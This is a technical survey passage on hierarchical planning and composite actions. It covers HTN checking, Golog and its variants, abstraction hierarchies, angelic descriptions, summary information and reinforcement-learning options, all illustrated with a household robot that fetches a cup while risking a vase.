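With insertion, a method can still require actions, such as three knocks on the door, but it can't prevent extra ones, such as a fourth knock. A programmer can therefore no longer rely on deleting m-passage to protect the vase, because the planner may insert "move(stool)" wherever that action is possible. It might do so if the kitchen door had a spring and the robot needed another way back.

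### Checking a plan against the methods

A computer can quickly check whether the methods allow a given plan, or the actions in a robot's log, if the tasks in every network have a fixed order. In the cup example, a person can check by comparing the log with the two refinements.

Checking a plan becomes hard when a robot mixes several errands. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, considered networks made up only of separate chains of primitive tasks. Each chain could be one errand with its steps in a fixed order. They proved that checking a plan against such a network is NP-complete, even with only two different actions and no preconditions or effects. Each "go" in the log might belong to any of the errands, and a wrong early guess may not be discovered until the end. No known algorithm is fast for all problems of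 this kind.

Brand and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for networks with a limited number of chains, plus any number of single tasks that can happen at any time. But they gave strong evidence that its running time must rise steeply as the number of chains grows. An auditor could therefore check the log of a robot that does two or three things at once, but would have more trouble with one that does twenty. The researchers then identified the conditions under which fast algorithms for primitive tasks also work for networks with compound ones.

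### Golog: a composite action as a program

Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, began from the situation calculus, the logic in which McCarthy and Hayes had described actions. (The name stands for "alGOl in LOGic", after the programming language Algol.) A Golog programmer describes each primitive action with an axiom for when it is possible. Reiter had also found a way to state what changes and what stays the same in a single axiom for each fluent. If the designer expects the vase to fall when the robot moves the stool, two of the axioms could be:

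```
Poss(open(door), s)       ≡  at(robot, door, s) ∧ hand_empty(s) ∧ ¬locked(door, s)

broken(vase, do(a, s))    ≡  (a = move(stool) ∧ on(vase, stool, s)) ∨ broken(vase, s)
```

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s. The second axiom means that the vase is broken after an action if the action moved the stool with the vase on it, or if the vase was already broken. Six actions and ten fluents need 16 such axioms, which also replace the nearly 60 extra statements that the earlier approach needed. Each fluent's axiom has to list every way that fluent can change.

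Programmers then combine primitive actions with tests, sequences, choices, loops and procedures. "Fetch" could be:

```
proc fetch(c)
   [ go(door); open(door)  |  go(passage); move(stool) ];
   collect(c)
endProc

proc collect(c)
   go(kitchen); grasp(c); go(user); hand_over(c)
endProc
```

The vertical bar means that the program can execute either side. The programmer leaves this choice open, and the interpreter makes it by reasoning about the axioms.

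The expression Do(δ, s, s′) means that the program δ, started in situation s, can finish in situation s′. It is an abbreviation that expands into a formula about primitive actions. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, restate the rules:

```
Do(a, s, s′)           =  Poss(a, s) ∧ s′ = do(a, s)
Do(φ?, s, s′)          =  φ is true in s ∧ s′ = s
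Do(δ₁; δ₂, s, s′)      =  ∃s″ ( Do(δ₁, s, s″) ∧ Do(δ₂, s″, s′) )
Do(δ₁ | δ₂, s, s′)     =  Do(δ₁, s, s′) ∨ Do(δ₂, s, s′)
Do(πx.δ(x), s, s′)     =  ∃x Do(δ(x), s, s′)
```

The second line is a test, which changes nothing but blocks the program if φ is false. The last lets the interpreter choose an object, such as any clean cup. A program can also repeat a part zero or more times, and the programmer can build "while" loops from repetition and tests. The formula for repetition needs second-order logic, which can refer to all sets of situations. Lin (2014) showed in *A First-Order Semantics for Golog and ConGolog under a Second-Order Induction Axiom* that simpler first-order formulas are enough given the general axioms about situations.

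### Running "fetch"

To run the program, the interpreter tries to prove that some s exists for which Do(fetch(cup), S₀, s) is true, where S₀ is the starting situation. Suppose that the door is locked and the axioms for S₀ include this fact:

1. The interpreter replaces "fetch(cup)" with the body of the procedure and tries the left side of the choice.
2. "Go(door)" is possible in S₀. "Open(door)" isn't possible in the situation after it, because the door is locked.
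3. The interpreter goes back and tries the right side. "Go(passage)" and "move(stool)" are both possible.
4. It replaces "collect(cup)" with its four actions and finds each of them possible in turn.

The proof yields a value for s:

```
do(hand_over(cup), do(go(user), do(grasp(cup), do(go(kitchen),
   do(move(stool), do(go(passage), S₀))))))
```

This is the plan, read from the inside out. The robot starts to move only once it has the plan, so it never drives to the locked door.

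If the programmer adds a test, "fetch(cup); ¬broken(vase)?", the interpreter rejects the route past the stool. It finds the other route if the door is unlocked, but otherwise it finds no execution and the robot stays where it is.

*High-level Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, 2024), a set of course slides by one of Golog's designers, includes a longer run. A lift is at floor 4, and people have pressed the buttons for floors 3 and 5. The program keeps serving the nearest requested floor until no buttons are on, then parks the lift at the bottom. Floors 3 and 5 are equally near, so the program doesn't determine which comes first. In one proof, the lift goes to floor 3, then to floor 5, then down to floor 0, with ten primitive actions in all.

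Lespérance describes Golog as a middle ground between planning and ordinary programming. If a program leaves no choices open, the interpreter only has to check that its actions are possible. A programmer can also write "do any actions, then test whether the goal is true", which turns the interpreter into a planner. Most useful programs leave open only the choices that the programmer can't settle in advance.

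### ConGolog and IndiGolog

A Golog program does one thing at a time. ConGolog, which De Giacomo and colleagues published in full in 2000, can run several programs together by interleaving their primitive actions. If one program reaches an action that isn't possible yet, it waits while the others continue. The programmer can give one program priority over another, and can write interrupts, which start a piece of code whenever a condition becomes true. ConGolog can also model actions by others, such as someone pressing a lift button.

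De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate proofs about such programs with two robots lifting a table. Each robot holds one end and repeatedly raises it by a fixed amount. Before each lift, it waits until its end is low enough relative to the other for one more lift to be safe. They prove that the table never tilts beyond a set limit, however the robots' actions interleave. Suppose that it did, and consider the first lift that tilted it too far. The robot had checked that this lift was safe. Between the check and the lift, only the other robot could have acted, and it could only have raised the lower end, which reduces the tilt. The lift was therefore still safe, which contradicts the assumption.

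Both languages still search for a complete execution before the first action. This doesn't suit a robot that runs for months or needs to look around before it can decide what to do. *IndiGolog*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, describes a version that runs a program one step at a time and uses what the robot senses along the way. Its drawback, which BDI agents share, is that the interpreter can't take back a choice once the robot has acted on it, for example by driving through a spring-loaded door.

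IndiGolog therefore has a search operator, Σ, which a programmer can put around any part of a program where the robot should look ahead. It works like Plan in CANPlan, which Sardina, one of IndiGolog's designers, also worked on. As the program runs, the interpreter compares what has happened with the execution the search found, and searches again if they differ.

The basic version of Σ doesn't check whether the robot will know enough to finish. Suppose that the robot doesn't know whether the door is locked and has the program:

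```
Σ( (wait | try_handle(door));
   if locked(door) then use_passage else use_door )
```

The search accepts waiting, because some way of finishing exists whether or not the door is locked. But after waiting, the robot still doesn't know which way to go, and it gets stuck. McCarthy and Hayes had described the same difficulty with the combination of a safe. More elaborate search operators make the robot try the handle first, or produce a plan with a branch for each result.

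### What each account makes provable

For the cup, "fetch" stands for the same two sequences of six actions in both HTN planning and Golog. In HTN planning, "fetch" is a name whose meaning anyone can change by adding a method. Golog treats it as a procedure whose meaning is the formula it expands into, and a programmer can add a route only by editing the procedure's body.

Golog programs rule out action sequences, just as methods do. Fritz, Baier and McIlraith made this explicit with a compiler that turns a ConGolog program into new axioms for the primitive actions, under which the only possible sequences are those the program permits. The size of the new axioms grows only with the square of the program's length, even if the program contains loops and recursion. This is consistent with Erol and colleagues' earlier proof that no such translation exists from HTN planning to STRIPS, because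 the situation calculus is a much richer language than STRIPS.

For someone who owns a vase, the useful question is whether every way of fetching the cup would leave it intact. In Golog, this is a formula to prove:

```
∀s ( Do(fetch(cup), S₀, s)  →  ¬broken(vase, s) )
```

The proof fails for the program above, because the route past the stool is a counterexample. It would succeed if the programmer removed that route. It would also succeed if the program had no executions at all, so the owner should check separately that the robot can fetch the cup. The table example has a similar gap, because its theorem covers only executions that finish. De Giacomo and colleagues note that proving the robots always finish would take more machinery.

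An HTN planner can answer the same question indirectly if the owner asks it for a plan that fetches the cup and ends with the vase broken. If the planner proves that no such plan exists, every plan for fetching the cup leaves the vase intact. However, it may search forever without proving this when tasks can include themselves as subtasks and their steps can be interleaved with those of other tasks.

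HTN planning in this form also assumes that all the facts are known at the start, so its answer holds for one starting state. Golog's axioms can leave facts unspecified, so a single proof can cover both a locked and an unlocked door. In practice, many Golog interpreters also assume complete information, because reasoning without it is slow. A person usually has to find proofs like the one about the table, though researchers have used a tool called CASLve to verify some non-trivial programs in an extension of ConGolog.

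Both kinds of proof are only as reliable as the descriptions of the primitive actions. Even when those are correct, neither account includes a description of the effects that "fetch" will or might have. McIlraith and Fadel, in *Planning with Complex Actions*, later computed such descriptions for Golog programs that are sure to finish. Without one, anyone who wants to know what "fetch" commits the robot to must work through its refinements or prove something about all of them. This is easy with two refinements, but each further choice multiplies their number, as happens in a plan library.

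## What an abstract step guarantees about the steps beneath it, 1991 to 2017

For a planning program, as for the owner of the vase, the possible ways to fill in a plan's details multiply. Many planners therefore choose the main steps first and work out the details afterwards. This saves work only if main steps that look right usually have workable details. From the early 1990s, researchers studied when a planner can rely on that, and how much it can determine about a step's details before choosing them.

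### ABSTRIPS and the downward refinement property

The method goes back to ABSTRIPS, which Sacerdoti published in 1974. ABSTRIPS gives each precondition a number for how critical it is. Conditions that no action can change get the highest numbers, and conditions that the robot can easily bring about, such as an open door, get low ones. The program first plans with only the most critical preconditions. It then restores the others level by level and inserts actions to meet them:

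```
ignoring doors and obstacles:
   go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup)

with doors and obstacles restored:
   go(door); open(door); go(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup)
```

An HTN planner replaces "fetch" with other steps, whereas ABSTRIPS keeps every step of the abstract plan and adds more between them. The robot couldn't carry out the abstract plan as it stands, because the door is closed. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) therefore treats such a plan as heuristic information about where to search, not as a solution.

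A bad hint can waste a lot of time. Suppose the user would accept any cup, there is a second one in the study, and the only way into the kitchen is through the door with the spring. A planner that ignores doors has no reason to prefer the study. If it chooses the kitchen, it will have to go back and change the abstract plan, because the robot can't open the door again with a cup in its hand.

A hierarchy of levels has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without revising the abstract plan. The hierarchy in the example with two cups lacks this property, because the planner can solve the problem but can't complete the abstract plan that goes to the kitchen.

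### How much search abstraction can save

Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that under ideal conditions the amount of search grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, instead of exponentially. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, restate the derivation. Suppose that a planner has b options at each step and needs a plan of n steps. Without abstraction it may have to examine bⁿ sequences. With one abstract level, it first finds a plan of k steps and then has k gaps to fill, each of which also takes k steps. If k² = n, the work is

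(k + 1) × bᵏ = (√n + 1) × b^√n

The planner can also use a whole series of levels, each with plans k times as long as the level above. It then needs log_k n levels, and the total is

(1 + k + k² + … + n/k) × bᵏ = (n − 1)/(k − 1) × bᵏ

Since b and k stay the same for longer plans, this grows in proportion to n. With ten options at each step, and k = 2 in the last column, the numbers are:

| Length of the plan | Without abstraction | With one abstract level | With a series of levels |
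|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 10¹⁶ | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| 64 steps | 10⁶⁴ | 900 million | 6,300 |
| 256 steps | 10²⁵⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 25,500 |

A computer that examined a billion sequences a second would need nearly four months to search for the 16-step plan without abstraction, but less than two millionths of a second with a series of abstraction levels.

Knoblock's assumptions are demanding. Longer plans must come with more levels, each level must be k times as detailed as the one above, and the gaps must all be the same size. The final plan must be the shortest possible, or at most a constant factor longer. Finally, the planner must never have to undo a choice outside the gap it is working on. This last assumption requires more than the downward refinement property, although Montgomery and Durfee equate the two. In the cup example, if the robot can use either the spring-loaded door or the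 passage, the four-step abstract plan has a refinement through the passage. But a planner that fills the gap before "go(kitchen)" with the door can't then fill the gap before "go(user)" and has to go back to the earlier gap.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all the assumptions. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The most abstract version includes only the largest disk, and each level below adds the next largest. Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on puzzles of different sizes. Its running time grew exponentially without abstraction and linearly with it. When they simulated separate computers working on the gaps at the same time, the running time grew only with the logarithm of the plan's length. They then tried a delivery task in which robots had to avoid collisions. Abstraction still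 helped, although the task broke many of the assumptions. When they relaxed the assumptions further, abstraction only added overhead.

The comparison with bⁿ also overstates the benefit of abstraction, because a planner that guesses well doesn't examine every sequence. *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) reports exponential savings for a search that covers the whole space, but smaller savings for a depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails. The difference depended on how often the depth-first search had to backtrack.

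*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that uses the descriptions of the actions to decide what to ignore at each level of abstraction. In Knoblock's tests, this took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds per problem. If the goal is to move boxes between rooms, ALPINE can treat doors as a detail, but if the goal is to have a certain door closed, it can't. ALPINE guarantees that filling in details will never undo what the abstract plan has achieved, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner can fill them in.

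One of ALPINE's rules, in its basic version, requires two conditions that the same action changes to be on the same level. If the designer lists both the clear passage and the broken vase as effects of "move(stool)", the planner has to consider them together and can't settle on a plan that keeps the vase intact and leave the passage for later.

### What happens when only some abstract plans work

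Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, had noticed that abstraction sometimes made planners slower. In their experiments it helped only where the planner could refine most abstract plans. They modelled the search as a tree. Each plan has B candidate refinements at the next level down, and each of those works with probability p. The downward refinement property corresponds to p = 1. For lower values, a formula from the theory of branching processes gives the chance that every line of refinement from a plan has failed within i levels:

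q₁ = (1 − p)ᴮ  qᵢ₊₁ = (1 − p + p × qᵢ)ᴮ

With two candidates for each plan, the formula gives:

| Chance that a candidate works | Every line fails at the next level | Every line fails within four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.2% |

Nearly every wrong plan fails when candidates rarely work, but most fail immediately and waste little work. Few plans fail when candidates nearly always work. When half the candidates work, more than half of the failures come only after the planner has refined the plan at least once. These late failures waste a lot of work because a plan k times as long has k times as many gaps to fill.

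Assuming that at least one line of refinement leads to a full solution, Bacchus and Yang found that the search grows linearly with the length of the plan when p is near 0 or near 1. In between, the search becomes much larger and can somewhat exceed a search without abstraction. Their program HIGHPOINT takes the levels that ALPINE proposes, estimates from trial problems how often refinement will succeed, and adjusts the levels accordingly.

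*Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) proved that abstraction can make plans exponentially longer even when every abstract plan has a refinement. Its example amounts to a row of n switches in pairs, all off at the start, and the goal is to turn on the last pair. In every pair after the first, one switch works only while both switches of the previous pair are off, and the other only while both are on. A planner that deals first with the switch needing "off" never has to reverse anything, and its plan has n steps. If the abstraction levels make it deal with the other switch first, it has to turn the earlier switches on, then off again. Each added pair then roughly doubles the work, and the plan has 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps. With 40 switches, the first plan has 40 steps and the second has more than two million.

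Both sets of levels have the downward refinement property, and ALPINE and HIGHPOINT can produce either. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing levels that allow the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do this quickly in every case. Knoblock objected that ALPINE has a rule for merging levels without goals, which would avoid the problem in this example. Bäckström and Jonsson replied that their results would still hold if every condition were part of the goal.

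### The angelic description of a composite action

An HTN planner's compound task has no effects of its own, so the planner can't tell whether "fetch; tidy up" will work without refining it. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, proposed a way to describe composite actions that often settles this question earlier. They describe a composite action h, in a state s, by the set of all states that some refinement of h can reach:

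Reach(s, h) = the states in which some refinement of h, started in s, can end

For two composite actions in a row, the planner starts the second from every state that the first can reach and combines the results. "Angelic" means that the agent itself chooses the refinement, so it can pick whichever result suits it. If an opponent were choosing, the agent would have to be ready for every possible result.

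The exact set may be too large to compute, so the planner uses two simpler ones. The upper set contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. The lower set contains only reachable states but may omit some. The planner then follows three rules:

1. If no state in the upper set meets the goal, it rejects the plan along with all its refinements.
2. If some state in the lower set meets the goal, it commits to the plan and stops considering alternatives.
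3. Otherwise, it refines one of the composite actions and tests the more detailed plans in the same way.

In the cup example, if the door is unlocked and has no spring, and the designer's entry for "move(stool)" includes the broken vase, "fetch(cup)" can end in two states. The user has the cup in both, and either the door is open and the vase intact, or the passage is clear and the vase broken. A simple upper set could require only that the robot is beside the user and the user has the cup. Because this leaves the door, passage and vase unspecified, it allows eight states, six of them unreachable. The lower set could contain just the result of going through the door.

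| Goal | Upper set | Lower set | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has the cup | Meets it | Meets it | Commits to "fetch" |
| The user has the cup and the vase is intact | Meets it | Meets it | Commits to "fetch", and will have to choose the door |
| The user has the cup, the vase is intact and the door is closed | Meets it | Doesn't | Refines "fetch", then rejects both routes |
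| The user has the cup and the robot is in the kitchen | Doesn't | Doesn't | Rejects "fetch" immediately |

After committing, the planner works out the details. It picks a final state from the lower set that meets the goal, then works backwards to find a state where each composite action could end and the next could start. Each of these states becomes the goal of a separate, smaller search.

In the spring-loaded door example, the abstract plan is "reach(kitchen); collect(cup)". The robot can end "reach(kitchen)" either behind a closed door with the passage blocked, or with the passage clear and the vase broken. No refinement of "collect(cup)" succeeds from the first state, so the planner, working backwards, gives "reach(kitchen)" the goal of getting to the kitchen with the passage clear. The robot moves the stool on the way in and, unlike the AgentSpeak robot, doesn't get stuck. If the lower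 set is correct, every plan the planner commits to has a refinement that works. This downward refinement property follows from how the sets are defined, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the hierarchy happening to have it.

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2008), in *Angelic Hierarchical Planning*, added costs to these descriptions, so that a planner can also prove that an abstract plan has the lowest cost. They also described an agent that acts before its plan is complete. Because abstract plans are short, this agent can look much further ahead in the same time than one that considers only primitive actions. Wolfe's thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, uses the example of earning a doctorate, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. Its best algorithm can find the lowest-cost plan that the hierarchy allows, and can do so exponentially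 faster than earlier algorithms.

Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, applied the idea to robot movement. In one of their problems, a robot has to reach its goal through doors that open only when it presses the right switches. For each abstract plan, the planner computes lower and upper bounds on the cost of the best way to carry it out. If one plan's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the planner discards the second plan without working out its movements. They proved that this never discards the best plan if the bounds are correct and refining a plan never loses any of the ways to carry it out. With these bounds, they found near-optimal movements in problems with 10¹³ states.

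The designer can also use costs to discourage damage. If a broken vase adds a large cost, the planner will choose the door whenever the robot can use it, but will still send the robot through the passage to fetch the cup if it can't.

### Lists of what a composite action must and may do

Another line of work attaches lists to composite actions. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) calls these lists summary information. They distinguish what must hold before or after every successful execution from what may hold in at least one, and they also cover resources such as fuel. Their purpose is to let several agents coordinate their plans while those plans are still abstract. If one robot's plan may need a passage and another's must block it, a planner can detect the conflict without knowing which route the first robot will take. According to the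 paper's analysis and experiments, summary information can make planning up to doubly exponentially faster under certain conditions, even when parts of the plan affect one another.

In 2016 de Silva, Sardina and Padgham, in *Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, showed how to compute lists of this kind for a BDI agent's plan library. Earlier methods mostly handled only fixed facts, whereas theirs can handle plans with variables, such as "fetch(x)". The computation starts with the primitive actions and works upwards:

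1. The must list of a primitive action contains all its effects.
2. For a sequence of steps, an effect stays on the must list if no later step might undo it. If a later step might undo it but won't necessarily do so, it goes on a second list, of "mentioned" effects. If a later step always undoes it, it appears on neither list.
3. For a goal with several plans, the must list contains only the effects that are on the must lists of all the plans. Everything else on any plan's lists is "mentioned".

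For the three AgentSpeak plans for the cup, the lists come out as follows. (The table leaves out the robot's position along the way, and this time the entry for "move(stool)" records only that the vase has moved.)

| Step | Must be true afterwards | May be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B, through the door | Robot in the kitchen, door open | |
| Plan C, through the passage | Robot in the kitchen, passage clear, vase moved | |
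| reach(kitchen) | Robot in the kitchen | Door open, passage clear, vase moved |
| grasp(cup) | Cup off the table, robot holding it | |
| go(user) | Robot beside the user | |
| hand_over(cup) | User has the cup, robot not holding it | |
| fetch(cup) | User has the cup, cup off the table, robot beside the user and not holding the cup | Door open, passage clear, vase moved |

Someone would need to see the last row before agreeing to "fetch the cup". The cup arrives in every refinement, and the vase moves in some. The computation finds this without enumerating the refinements, in time at most polynomial in the size of the plan library and action descriptions. A library with ten subgoals and three plans for each allows 59,049 combinations, but the computation processes only the 30 plans and ten subgoals. De Silva and colleagues assume that no goal contains itself as a subgoal, which also excludes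 the tasks that made HTN planning undecidable.

They proved that every effect on a must list holds after every successful execution. The must list can be incomplete, though, because the computation doesn't check whether one step rules out a plan for a later one. In their example, an agent goes to work on Fridays, has drinks and travels home. It may drive only if sober, so it never does. The computation still records "fuel used" as a possible effect and does not detect that the agent must be without a car, which the taxi and bus plans require. The same happens with the spring-loaded door. Every successful refinement of "fetch(cup)" then goes through the passage, so the vase is certain to move but stays on the "may" list. Someone reading the list would know about the risk but underestimate it.

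The lists omit effects that a later step always undoes, which is a bigger problem for a user who is worried about the vase. De Silva and colleagues' main example is a Mars rover that picks up soil, analyses it and drops it. "Has a soil sample" is on neither list for the whole task, because the rover no longer has the sample at the end. If the robot put the stool and vase back after each errand, "vase moved" would likewise disappear from both lists. The lists would correctly describe the final state, but the user may not want the robot to pick up the vase at all. Angelic descriptions have the same limitation, since they cover only the states in which an action can end.

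De Silva and colleagues also use the lists to build plans out of composite actions. They give an ordinary planner an operator for each composite action, with its "must" list as the effects. Suppose the planner produces "fetch(cup); water_flowers", and the robot can water the flowers only if the vase is on its stool in the passage. The planner accepts this plan because the "must" list for "fetch" does not include the vase. A separate check then compares the "may" list with the preconditions of later steps, and it would find the conflict. If the check finds no conflict, the plan has at least one refinement that works. If the plan did not include watering the flowers, the check would ignore the vase, as PLANEX would have.

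### One refinement that works or all of them

A planner and the owner of the vase ask different questions about "fetch(cup)":

```
planner:   does SOME state in Reach(s, fetch(cup)) meet the goal?
owner:     is the vase intact in EVERY state in Reach(s, fetch(cup))?
```

With the door unlocked and without a spring, the answer to the planner's question is yes, even for the goal "the user has the cup and the vase is intact", but the answer to the owner's question is no. The planner's answer is enough for the owner if the robot has adopted the whole goal, because it will then choose a refinement that achieves it. If the robot has adopted only "the user has the cup", it may choose either route. Like Bratman's second pilot, it can expect the damage without being committed to avoiding it.

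The owner can also use the angelic sets, but to check for an unwanted outcome rather than a goal. If the vase is intact in every state of the upper set, no refinement breaks it. If it is broken in any state of the lower set, at least one refinement breaks it. In the cup example, the upper set includes states where the vase is broken, but the lower set contains only the result of using the door, which leaves the vase intact. The owner would therefore have to refine "fetch" to find out whether any refinement breaks the vase.

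Designers choose these sets to make planning fast, so they have little reason to make the upper set precise about a vase that isn't part of any goal. The lists from de Silva and colleagues' method are more useful to the owner, because every effect that still holds at the end of some refinement appears on one of the two. If "vase moved" were on neither, the owner could conclude that no refinement leaves the vase in a different place.

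The lists can also cause false alarms. "Vase moved" would stay on the "may" list even if the robot could never reach the passage. An owner who refused every plan with "vase moved" on that list might go without a cup that the robot could have fetched safely. A less strict owner could ask for a refinement in which the vase stays put and approve that instead of "fetch".

### Two theories of the same agent

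In 2017 Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance proposed describing an agent with two theories in the situation calculus, one of its detailed actions and one of its abstract actions. A mapping between the theories assigns a ConGolog program of detailed actions to each abstract action, and a formula about detailed facts to each abstract fact. For the household robot, it could map "fetch(cup)" to the procedure with the two routes, and "served(user)" to "the user has the cup". *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives a later account of their approach.

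The abstract theory is sound if its situations match the detailed ones in a relation called a bisimulation. Matching situations agree on all the abstract facts. If an action is possible in the abstract situation, the robot can complete the corresponding program in the detailed one. However the robot completes the program, the resulting situations must match again. So if a plan provably works in a sound abstract theory, the robot has a way to carry it out in detail.

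Because all completions must match, this approach comes closer to answering the owner's question. If the abstract theory contains only the fact "served(user)", both routes give the same result and the theory can be sound. If the designer adds "broken(vase)", no theory with these facts and this mapping is sound. When the door is unlocked, one route breaks the vase and the other leaves it intact, but the abstract action "fetch" can have only one result. The designer could remove a route, or leave the vase out of the abstract theory. Another option is to split "fetch" into "fetch by the door" and "fetch by the passage", which would show the choice of route in the abstract plan.

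Besides planning, people can use an abstract theory to explain in a few words what the system has done, for example "the robot fetched the cup" instead of six detailed actions. That explanation is correct for both routes, but it covers the vase only if the designer included the relevant facts.

Banihashemi and colleagues later extended the approach to agents that learn about the world while acting, and to actions whose results depend partly on the environment. Other researchers have used it in generalized planning, which looks for one strategy that solves a class of problems. Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner had earlier defined abstract actions for generalized planning by their effects on features that all the problems share, such as the number of objects still in the way. They showed that if the abstraction is sound, a strategy that solves the abstract problem also gives a solution to each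 original one.

### When the descriptions leave something out

All these methods assume that the descriptions of the primitive actions are correct. Suppose that the entry for "move(stool)" again lists only a clear passage, as it did in the first version of the cup example. Nothing then makes ALPINE put the vase and the passage on the same level. In the angelic sets, the vase is intact whichever route the robot takes. A planner with the goal "the user has the cup and the vase is intact" will commit to "fetch", as before, but may now choose the passage and count it as a success. The vase disappears from the "may" list, so an owner who relies on that list will wrongly believe the vase is safe. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance's method can show that an abstract theory matches the detailed one, but both theories can still be wrong about the vase.

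Designers also leave facts out deliberately to keep their models small. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (2016) examines what happens when they remove a type of fact, or one of the objects that an action refers to. If the model no longer records what is standing on the stool, "move(stool)" can have different results in situations that look identical to the planner. The paper handles some of this uncertainty with angelic descriptions, which suit details that the robot will settle later, such as where on the tray it puts the cup. But the robot doesn't choose whether a vase on the stool falls, and a planner that described the fall angelically could commit to moving the stool on the assumption that the vase will stay upright.

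The lists may still help a person when the action descriptions are incomplete. Even if nobody recorded the vase, "passage clear" remains on the "may" list for "fetch(cup)". A user who knows what is blocking the passage can ask how the robot will clear it.

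## Which actions to offer: learned skills and software tools, 1999 to 2026

A designer who can describe "fetch" accurately still has to decide whether to make it one of the agent's actions. Researchers have studied this choice by giving agents different sets of actions and measuring how quickly they plan or learn and how often they succeed. The earliest such work added finished plans to the actions of STRIPS.

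### Saved plans and what they cost

In 1972, Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart described a version of STRIPS that reuses saved plans, and called each saved plan a MACROP. Before saving a plan, STRIPS replaced the specific objects in it with variables, so a plan for fetching a cup from the kitchen could later be used to fetch a book from the study.

In the 1980s Richard Korf used saved sequences of turns to solve Rubik's Cube. His program filled a table with sequences that each put one more piece in place and have the earlier pieces back in position by the end. With a full table, it could solve any scrambled cube without searching. Many of the sequences disturb the earlier pieces along the way. Like the Mars rover's soil sample, that disturbance would be missing from a list of the sequence's final effects.

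Steven Minton found that a planner that saves plans indiscriminately can become slower than one that saves none, because it has to consider every saved plan at every step. In the cup example, ten options at each of six steps give a million sequences. If the planner saves the last four steps as one action, "collect", the plan has three steps with 11 options each, or 1,331 sequences. If it has also saved 99 other plans, each step has 110 options and there are 1,331,000 sequences, more than at the start. On an errand where no saved plan helps, the planner needs six steps again, and there are nearly 1.8 trillion sequences. Minton had the planner keep only the plans that saved more time than it spent considering them.

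### Options

A saved plan is a list of steps, so it can't respond to what happens along the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a more flexible kind of composite action for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards what to do in each state. They called it an option. It consists of:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it
- a policy, which selects an action in each state (or gives each action a probability)
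- a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts one step. An agent can therefore compare "turn the wheels" with "go to the kitchen" using one equation:

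```
V(s)  =  max  E[ r + γᵏ V(s′) ]
          o
```

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the agent picks the option o that gives the maximum. The option takes k time steps, yields a total reward r and ends in state s′. E is the average over the possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the cup and γ is 0.9. From the kitchen, delivery takes six time steps if the way back is clear, so being in the kitchen is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Getting there takes five steps through the door and eight through the passage:

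```
door, no spring:     0.9⁵ × 0.59  =  0.35
door with a spring:  0.9⁵ × 0     =  0
passage:             0.9⁸ × 0.59  =  0.25
```

The robot uses the door unless the door has a spring, because the equation includes the value of the state in which the option leaves the robot. A penalty for breaking the vase would work much like the costs in angelic planning, by lowering r for the passage.

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent could move one cell at a time, or use options that took it from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two doorways. The planning method improves its estimates of V in rounds. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With only options and the goal in a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the options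 alone could not solve the problem, since they led only to doorways. With both kinds of action, the estimates were close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

They also showed how an agent can interrupt an option. At each step, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if switching is better. They proved that this never lowers the expected reward if the values are correct. Bratman wanted agents to reconsider rarely because deliberation takes time, but here the agent has already computed the values, so reconsidering takes little time.

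### When a hierarchy excludes the best behaviour

In Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns how to do each one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* explains that this leaves the agent with fewer possibilities to search, but may leave out the best one. In its example, a robot has to get from the left of two rooms to a goal in the right one, and each move costs 1. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room, by either of two doors, and another for reaching the goal. Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one:

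| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

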